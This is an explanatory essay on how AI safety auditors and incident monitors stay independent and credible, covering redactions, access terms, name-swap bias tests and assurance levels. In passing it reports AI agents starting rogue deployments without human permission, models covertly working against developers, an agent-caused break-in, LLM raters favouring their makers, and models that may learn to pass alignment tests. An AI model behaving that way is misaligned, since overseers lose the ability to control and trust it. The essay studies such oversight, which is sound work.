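Public admissions like Ban's are rare, so researchers usually look for bias across many verdicts. Judith Kelley (2009), in *D-Minus Elections*, studied why international observers sometimes endorse badly flawed elections. She found that their verdicts reflected not only the irregularities at the polls but also the interests of the observers' member states and donors, and other concerns such as avoiding violence. Observers who want to avoid violence may approve a bad election without favouring either candidate, although the winner benefits.

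Nils Steiner (2016) tested Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties and gets much of its money from the US government. In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias*, he compared its scores with other measures of democracy and asked whether ties to the United States explained the differences. In simplified form, such a test fits an equation like this:

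score = a + b × (other measures of democracy) + c × (ties to the United States)

If Freedom House judged countries only on their democracy, and the other measures captured democracy well, c would be close to zero. Steiner found that countries with closer American ties got better scores than the other measures would predict. The evidence was much clearer for the Cold War than for later years. One weakness of the method is that the other measures may be biased themselves. If they were unfair to American allies, an accurate Freedom House score would look too generous.

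The test needs many cases. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, which is too few, but an incident database with more than a thousand entries might be enough. Researchers could check whether a monitor rates one company's incidents as less severe than other monitors do, after accounting for the number of people hurt and the money lost.

#### Name-swap tests

An experiment can avoid much of this uncertainty. The auditor takes an incident report, changes only the developer's name, and has both versions rated. Since the facts are identical, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name. Economists have long used this method to study hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black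 names.

The test would be especially useful for incident monitors that use language models as raters, because AI developers make those models. All eight models in MIT's pilot came from companies whose products can appear in the incidents. MIT did not swap any names, but it reported that when the models got the EU's risk level wrong, they rated it too high 43% of the time and too low 57% of the time. That suggests no strong general lean towards high or low ratings, but it cannot rule out favouritism, because a model that underrated its maker's incidents and overrated rivals' incidents could produce the same percentages.

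Research gives some reason to worry that a language model would be lenient towards its own maker. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found signs that GPT-4 and an early version of Claude preferred their own answers to those of other models, but there was too little data to be sure. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that as models were trained to recognise their own text more accurately, they favoured it more. Both studies concern text that a model wrote, and a model could prefer its own style of writing without being lenient about its maker's accidents, so neither can replace a test on incidents.

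Suppose a monitor uses a language model made by Cedar, one of the invented developers, to rate the severity of 200 incidents. It rates each incident once with Cedar named as the developer and once with its rival Elm:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Same rating under both names | 170 |
| More severe when the report names Elm | 24 |
| More severe when the report names Cedar | 6 |

Some of the 30 differences may be random, since the models in MIT's pilot did not always repeat their own ratings. But random differences should go in both directions about equally often, and these favour Cedar by four to one. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 700 tests. Cedar's name lowered the rating in a net 18 of the 200 incidents, or 9%, which would be a large enough effect to matter.

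The auditor has to swap the names of products and executives along with the company's, because a report that names Elm but still mentions Cedar's chatbot or chief executive will confuse the rater. A model may also recognise a famous case, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, even with the names changed. A third version with an unknown company's name would help show whether the model rates Cedar too leniently or Elm too harshly. Human raters would notice the same report appearing twice, so the auditor should give each version to a different, randomly chosen group.

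If changing the company's name changes the rating, that is evidence of bias only if the name should not matter. If the codebook tells raters to treat a company's repeated failures as more serious, a company with a worse record should get a higher severity rating. The auditor can control for this by stating the same record in both versions of the case.

### False balance

An auditor's findings should follow the evidence about each company, even if most of them concern one company or one country. An auditor who fears an accusation of bias may instead try to publish the same number of bad findings about each side. *Neutrality and Impartiality* raises the similar question of whether an impartial aid organisation must share relief equally between the victims on both sides of a war. Under the Red Cross definition it must not, because help depends on need alone. If one side has 90 wounded and the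 other has 10, equal shares would give each patient on the second side nine times as much.

In the July 2026 index, one of the five American-owned companies failed, as did one of the three Chinese companies and the only European one, Mistral. The Future of Life Institute presented this as a sign that inadequate safety is a global problem. It may be, but the equal numbers of failures come from groups of very different sizes. If the index had included a second European company with a record as poor as Mistral's, an auditor who wanted one failure per region would have had to pass it.

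## Cooperation: how developers grant, limit and withdraw access

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to examine its systems may lose that access if it gives a harsh label, but readers have little reason to trust a lenient one. This problem exists even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, but it can't study Anthropic's unreleased models unless Anthropic agrees. Monitors that use public sources depend less on developers' cooperation, although companies can still withhold some evidence, as four did when they ignored the AI Safety Index's survey.

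### A simple model of cooperation

Whether a developer agrees to an assessment depends on four things. Let B be the benefit of being assessed, such as buyers' trust, and p the chance of a bad label. L is what a bad label would cost the developer, and R is what it would cost to refuse the assessment, for instance in fines or bad publicity. The developer cooperates if

B − pL ≥ −R

The left side is what the developer expects to gain or lose from the assessment, and the right side is what it loses by refusing. Suppose B is 2, p is 0.3, L is 10 and refusing costs nothing. The expected cost of a bad label is 3, which is more than the benefit, so the developer refuses. Several changes could make it agree:

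| Change | B − pL | −R | Does the developer cooperate? | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | No | No label |
| Refusing costs 2 | −1 | −2 | Yes | Stays honest |
| The auditor softens, so p falls to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Yes, barely | Too lenient |
| The developer can redact damaging details, so L falls to 6 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes | Can stay honest, but readers see less of the evidence |

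An auditor that softens in this way withholds a third of the bad labels it should give, and it may still lose its access before long. Readers who notice the leniency will trust good labels less, so the benefit of being assessed will shrink. If B fell from 2 to 1, the developer would refuse again, even though the auditor had given up its honesty to get access.

In the model, when refusing carries no penalty, a developer with these gains and losses agrees to be assessed only if its chance of a bad label is 20% or less. Riskier developers stay out, so published assessments would make the industry look safer than it is. If refusing carries a penalty of 2, developers with up to a 40% chance of a bad label agree.

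Keeping a developer in an assessment is harder than getting it to start. Once the developer has read a draft with a bad label, p is 1, and it will withdraw unless it would lose at least 8 by doing so. An auditor that lets companies leave quietly at this stage will therefore lose its most important findings.

Companies cannot put exact numbers on p, L or R, and some want an assessment because it might reveal faults before their customers find them. The model is still useful for examining actual agreements, because most of the disputed terms change at least one of these values.

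### Control over publication

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study from which companies could withdraw quietly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

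METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

The need for good relations with the companies also affected smaller decisions. METR disclosed that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful auditor might do the same, but one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to judge unflattering claims irrelevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, though METR had needed approval to publish some earlier evaluations.

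Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

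Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The claims about the negotiations come from anonymous sources, but Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

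The companies' main worry was that evaluators would leak trade secrets, and negotiators discussed having laboratory staff watch the embedded teams at work. The worry is reasonable, but the same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. One example would be a new training method that makes a model much better at hacking.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow assessors to interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an employee can contradict the company's account without a manager listening. Prompt publication prevents a company from holding back a report until the model is on sale. Disclosing redactions lets readers decide how far to rely on the remaining evidence.

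Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow, agreed questions | Reports that Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Reports without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public | None named |
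| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

METR's access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

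SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in a much weaker position because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsher review or, if no review appears, whether the findings were the reason. The label "independently evaluated" could apply to both SecureBio's work and METR's, so readers also need to know the tier.

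Even METR did some of its work that autumn under older terms. On 20 October it published its review of the section on misaligned behaviour in the August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions while it was reviewing the draft. That is reassuring about this review but not about the veto, because the public never sees a review that a company has vetoed.

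### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best-documented case of an AI developer using redaction rights is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, says Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, although these excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

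METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public version still included some evidence for METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal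 polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence.

The redactions did more damage to the forecast. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis to judge for themselves whether progress will keep accelerating, and without it they have to rely on METR's conclusion.

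Anthropic's redactions left at least one unwelcome finding in place. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an AP story published by KSL, METR wrote that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The criticism appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had plenty of reasons to want it removed.

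Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but they justify hiding the same facts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redaction protected the public or the company's commercial interests.

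Six weeks before METR published a report without most of its best evidence, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, explained the drawback of relying on an evaluator's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. She concluded that the evidence itself should be public so that the field can develop standards.

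A few people outside METR and Anthropic could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would spare readers from relying on METR alone without making the full report public. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report. Congress would need technical advisers to judge it, and the most qualified ones may have ties to Anthropic or its rivals.

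Anthropic gave METR much wider access in August, three months after METR (2026) criticised the company's evidence on automated research, so evaluators evidently do not always lose access after an unflattering review. But that review did not dispute Anthropic's conclusion, and by the autumn a series of incidents had put developers under pressure to accept outside scrutiny. Anthropic might have reacted differently to a finding that delayed a product.

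### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover four separate assessments, which differ considerably in purpose and in what the public will learn. Their terms, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and describes them, include the following:

| Evaluator | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
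| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the companies have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
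| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing the inside of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms protect its conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and it promises to list the questions it could not assess.

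The rule on what employees say is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, and the relevant logs no longer existed. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's claim. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that leave no written record.

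Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge because the assessments are brief, evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged that it covered less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

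According to OpenAI, the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The company said it had developed the procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It added that the industry had yet to agree on standards for such work. It also called this a first phase. Two of the four evaluators have tentative plans for further studies with OpenAI.

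OpenAI's argument is a good reason to start small, since neither side has much experience with embedding evaluators. But it does not show that the agreements fulfil a promise of employee-level access. The critics' case is strong here because it relies on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published themselves. Their case would be weaker if later phases gave evaluators wider access and let them choose what to investigate.

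#### The dismissal of three employees

Before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the researchers had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations.

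Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who sends an evaluator a confidential document may break a company rule and also help the evaluator do its job. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared, whether OpenAI had authorised it, and whether the company had punished similar breaches unrelated to evaluators, none of which is public.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever the real reason for them was. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. That is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company. But according to Mowshowitz, all three dismissed employees had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, so colleagues may well have linked the dismissals to the report themselves.

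Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they noticed gaps in the data. Reuters reports that the evaluators also edited the tone and emphasis of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but disclosed that they had made some decisions partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. A written promise that employees may speak privately to evaluators, with clear rules on what they can share, would protect staff and the company's secrets.

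### Too little time to test

A developer can also lower its chance of a bad label by leaving the evaluator too little time to find a problem. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment. It disclosed this under AEF-1, the voluntary standard that lists 20 business days or more as the time often needed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

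Short tests are especially poor at finding rare problems. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 500 conversations on a subject, and an evaluator can test 50 conversations a day. The evaluator has about a 33% chance of seeing the problem at least once in four days, and about an 86% chance in 20 days. The developer would therefore be much less likely to get a bad label after the four-day test, even if the evaluator were equally honest and skilled in both.

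Extra days do not always help this much. An evaluator may find a common fault within hours, and a longer test with a poor method will keep missing the same faults. Some of the shortage of time may result from tight release schedules rather than a wish to avoid bad results. Readers need to know the number of days in either case, and the AEF-1 disclosure made it public. NPR reports that the EU AI Act recommends outside evaluation to large developers but does not require it. Evaluators offered four days therefore usually have to accept them or do no test.

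### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspections are a useful comparison because a country can end inspectors' access even when a treaty grants it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 12 June 2025 its board declared that Iran was breaching its obligations, the first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years. Within three weeks, Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency.

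That summary makes it look as though the finding cost the agency its access, but much else happened in those three weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The agency's board finds Iran in breach; Iran announces a new uranium enrichment site |
| 13 June | Israel begins bombing Iran, including its nuclear sites |
| 22 June | The United States bombs three nuclear sites |
| 25 June | Iran's parliament votes to suspend cooperation with the agency |
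| 2 July | The suspension becomes law |

Iran first responded to the finding by expanding its nuclear programme. It suspended cooperation only after the bombing, and the new law made any resumption depend on the security of its nuclear sites and scientists. Iranian officials also blamed the agency, claiming that its report and the board's vote had given Israel a pretext, and they objected that the agency's head had not condemned the attacks. The finding probably contributed to the suspension, but nobody can know whether Iran would have suspended cooperation without the war.

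Other episodes show a closer link. In June 2022, with no war under way, Iran began removing 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras the same week the board censured it. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. When the board passed another critical resolution that November, Iran announced the end of the agreement the same day. But it had already called the agreement void after UN sanctions returned in September, so the resolution was not the only cause.

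Iran faced serious consequences for refusing inspections, including sanctions, but withdrew access anyway. After the attacks, it could also argue that inspections were more dangerous than before, because information about its sites might help someone bomb them. A legal duty to cooperate makes the consequences of refusal more serious but doesn't make refusal impossible. AI developers have less reason to fear inspection than a country under attack, but most of them also have much less to lose by refusing.

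Before the war, the agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Without access to the bombed sites, it could no longer verify where that material was. An AI evaluator that lost access for six months would have a similar gap, because it could not easily reconstruct what a company's unreleased models had done during that time. Its last published label would also go out of date, and readers might keep relying on it.

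### The disclosure penalty

Developers can suffer for being open even when no evaluator is involved. A company that searches carefully for incidents and reports them all will look worse in a public count than a company that does neither. Executives who see this have a reason to report fewer incidents, or to search less so that they have none to report.

Suppose that Cedar and Elm, the invented developers, both run AI agents for a year:

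| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 60 |
| Share the company found and reported | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents in the public count | 18 | 6 |

Elm had three times as many incidents but appears three times as safe. An auditor sees only the bottom row.

#### Rates

Dividing incident counts by the amount of use corrects for a company's size. If Cedar's agents completed 9 million tasks and Elm's completed 1 million, Cedar reported two incidents per million tasks and Elm reported six, so Elm now correctly looks worse. But if both companies' agents completed the same number of tasks, the rates would be as misleading as the counts, because a rate does not correct for how hard each company looked for incidents.

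That requires an estimate of how many incidents each company does not report. One method is to use incidents that outsiders discover independently, such as those that victims or journalists report. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents at each company, of which Cedar had already disclosed nine and Elm one. The auditor can then estimate that Cedar reports about 90% of its incidents and Elm about 10%. Dividing Cedar's public count by its share gives an estimate of 18 / 0.9 = 20 incidents, and doing the same for Elm gives 6 / 0.1 = 60.

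In practice the estimates would be much rougher. Ten cases is a small sample, and outsiders tend to notice dramatic incidents, which companies are also more likely to report. Both companies would therefore appear to report a larger share of their incidents than they do, so the estimated totals would be too low. An evaluator with inside access could get better estimates by searching an equal-sized random sample of each company's logs with the same method.

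Monitors could also record who disclosed each incident first. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, while Anthropic announced its models' three breaches itself. Counting only incidents that outsiders found first would avoid penalising companies for volunteering information, but it would favour companies whose incidents are hard to see from outside.

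Leaving out companies' names is another way to reduce the penalty. California's planned annual incident summaries will do this, and METR did it partly by not comparing the four companies in its pilot. Anonymity may make companies more candid, but it doesn't help buyers choose a product. It therefore suits a regulator studying how accidents happen better than it suits a ranking.

#### Refusal notices

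An auditor can discourage silence by publishing the name of every company it asked, the date, and whether the company agreed, refused or withdrew. In the first example of the model, the developer would cooperate if refusing reduced its payoff by only 1, so a notice might be enough without any law. The auditor should announce this policy before it approaches anyone. Otherwise, a company could reasonably complain that the notice was a punishment for refusing.

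Notices work partly because readers draw conclusions from silence. Suppose an honest assessment would score three companies 8, 5 and 2, and readers assume a silent company would score the average, 5. The company with an 8 gains by taking part. Readers then know that the other two average 3.5, so the company with a 5 also gains by taking part. That leaves only the company with a 2, and readers can largely infer its low score from its silence.

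This doesn't work if companies refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, so a notice should include the company's own explanation in a sentence or two. It should also state what the auditor asked for, because refusing to hand over a model's source code is quite different from refusing to answer ten questions. If a company withdraws, the notice should say whether the company had already seen a draft and so knew what its label would be.

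#### Statements of limits

A company that allows a deep assessment can look worse than one that allows a shallow one, because the evaluator had a better chance of finding faults. Stating an assessment's limits next to the label can correct for this. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had four days, so readers can avoid giving OpenAI the same credit as a developer that allowed 20.

METR's redaction statements are useful, but METR has some discretion over which redactions to mention. In its spring pilot, it explicitly noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Companies removed several interesting supporting details without any such note. A stricter rule would require evaluators to report every redaction, with its general subject and the conclusion it affects, so that readers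 could judge its importance. Some redactions would be hard to describe without revealing the secret, a problem METR encountered in its November report, but evaluators could still publish the number of these redactions.

The same statement should cover the terms of publication, because "No serious problems found" means less if the developer could veto the report than if the evaluator could publish freely. For a first-tier evaluator at Anthropic, the label might read: "No serious problems found in a review limited to one chapter; Anthropic approved publication."

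## Credibility: how an auditor's own classifications can be checked

A label is credible when a reader has good reason to rely on it without seeing the evidence behind it. Most readers of AI classifications can't see that evidence. A hospital that buys software can't inspect a developer's internal models, and even specialists could not read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report. These readers can only check how the auditor reached its label, so the auditor has to publish enough about its procedure to make that possible.

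A credible label can still be wrong, because careful raters sometimes have poor evidence. A reader can at least check seven things:

- The codebook, in the version the raters used, gives the label's exact meaning.
- An evidence grade separates how bad an incident was from how well anyone has established it.
- Written reasons connect the facts to a rule, so a reader can spot a rule that the auditor misapplied.
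- Any dissent by a rater warns that the case was close.
- A list of conflicts covers the auditor's and the raters' ties to the companies involved.
- A statement of limits covers what the auditor could not see, test or publish.
- A record of corrections preserves earlier labels and the reasons for changing them.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) covers part of this list. Its criteria for accepting a new set of categories include definitions clear enough to resolve disputes and an account of how the categories were developed. The categories should also describe incidents without blaming anyone. But a rater may not follow even a good codebook in a particular case, so readers also need a record of each decision.

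### One incident from first report to revision

Suppose Alder, the invented auditor whose raters disagreed about the word "severe", has rewritten its codebook. An incident is now severe if it caused an injury needing hospital treatment or a loss of more than $1 million, moderate if it caused a smaller but real loss, and minor if it caused only inconvenience.

In March, a newspaper reports that an AI booking agent at a clinic cancelled 340 appointments overnight. Staff rebooked nearly all of them within a week, which cost $20,000, but one patient was in intensive care two days after missing a dialysis session. Cedar, one of the invented developers, built the agent.

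An editor at Alder saves the article and the clinic's public statement, checks that the event is not already in the database, and notes which source supports each fact. The editor then makes a copy that replaces Cedar's name with "Developer 1" and the clinic's with "Deployer 1". Few raters would recognise this case from the copy, though they might still recognise a famous one.

Two raters code the copy separately. One chooses "severe" because of the patient in intensive care. The other chooses "moderate" because neither source establishes that the missed session put the patient there. A third person, the adjudicator, reads both explanations and settles on "moderate". The adjudicator marks the injury as "potential", a term from the taxonomy of technical failures that Paeth and colleagues describe. The first rater writes a two-sentence dissent.

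Alder sends the draft to Cedar and the clinic and gives them ten working days to reply. Cedar sends logs showing that the clinic had switched off a step in which staff confirm cancellations, and asks Alder to lower the rating to "minor". Alder adds to the record that the step was switched off, because the logs prove it. It keeps the rating because severity depends on the harm, and the logs are only evidence of who was responsible. If neither party had replied, Alder would have published on the eleventh working day and noted that it had received no reply.

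In the published entry, Alder labels the case moderate and notes that the cause of one injury is unconfirmed and that one of the three people who assessed the case considered it severe. Cedar's reply appears beside the entry. In July, the clinic's own inquiry concludes that the missed session did cause the patient's collapse. Alder changes the label to "severe", dates the change and leaves the old label visible, so anyone who used the March data can see why the count of severe incidents has risen.

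The procedure takes much longer than asking one person for a label. The times below are also invented:

| Step | Failure it guards against | Staff time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Duplicate records and untraceable facts | 3 hours | 1 day |
| Hiding names | Leniency or harshness towards a known company | 1 hour | None |
| Two separate codings | One rater's slip or habit deciding the label | 4 hours | 1 day |
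| Adjudication | The more forceful rater winning the argument | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Reply from the developer and deployer | Errors that only the parties can spot | 4 hours | 10 working days |
| Publication with dissent | A close call that looks certain | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Revision | Outdated labels and unexplained changes | 3 hours | Whenever new evidence appears |

The first six steps take 16 hours of work per incident. A single rater who did only the intake, one coding and the publication would need seven hours. For the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker, the full procedure would take 25,600 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. An auditor could reserve it for labels that are severe, disputed or likely to have legal consequences, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often the single-rater method gives a different answer.

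Waiting for replies is a more serious problem if other people are still in danger. Alder could announce on the first day that the agent had cancelled the appointments, which nobody disputes, and mark the severity as "under review".

### Appeals

Cedar's logs contained a fact that Alder could not have learned otherwise, and such cases are the main argument for letting companies respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set points at which to correct errors and add context, including their objections in the final record, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. Companies may also want to appeal after publication, but large companies have the resources to appeal much more often than small auditors can respond.

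If Cedar contested 30 labels and each appeal took Alder eight hours, Alder would lose 240 hours, or six weeks of one employee's time. The appeals would be a minor expense for Cedar's legal department. An auditor that foresees this may soften its labels to avoid the work.

Alder could limit the burden of appeals by allowing only one per label, within 30 days, and only if the company identifies a factual error or a rule the raters misapplied. The label would stay public during the appeal, marked as contested, so that Cedar would gain nothing from delay. People who had no part in the original decision would hear the appeal, and Alder would publish each company's appeals and their results.

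Appeals can also bias a set of labels, even if the auditor decides every appeal correctly. Suppose that 10 of Alder's 100 labels are too harsh and 10 are too lenient. Developers contest the 10 harsh labels and win each time, but nobody contests the lenient ones. Alder now has half as many errors, but all of them favour developers. To prevent this, Alder should let injured people and other affected parties appeal too, and recheck a random sample of uncontested labels.

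An auditor's own rules cannot stop a company from suing, so without legal protection a small auditor could follow every rule above and still go bankrupt defending a correct label. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may turn down work on the riskiest systems because their possible liability is so much larger than their fees. They propose legal protection for good-faith audits if the auditor followed established practice. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. With such protections, the benefit of catching errors seems to outweigh the burden of appeals.

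### AI Assurance Levels

Alder's entry would let a reader trace how it reached the label, but some audits also need a measure of how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
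| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the inside of systems, sample logs, past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
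| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the auditor no longer assumes that the company is honest, but still assumes that its monitoring works. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a party that expects cheating, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

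In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

A stated level makes it harder to present a shallow audit as a deep one. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A headline could describe both as "passed an independent audit", but a buyer who saw the levels would know that the first auditor had not checked the company's procedures in practice. SecureBio had four business days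 with Astra, which is less time than even a typical AAL-1 assessment takes.

A label also needs to specify which systems the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that run many models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find the public product safe and miss a riskier internal system. That finding can also go out of date within days if the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assurance to lapse or drop to a lower level after any important change, instead of lasting until the next annual report.

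The levels describe an auditor's access and effort better than its skill, and no official body yet checks whether an auditor has claimed the right level. A company could also advertise an "AAL-1 audit" to customers who don't know that AAL-1 is the lowest level.

### The case for public evidence

Even full access may not help if nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for ordinary auditing, and gives the example of alignment tests. A company may report good results, but outsiders can hardly tell whether its training simply taught the model to do well on the tests. An auditor with AAL-3 access could confirm every score and still not know whether the model was safe.

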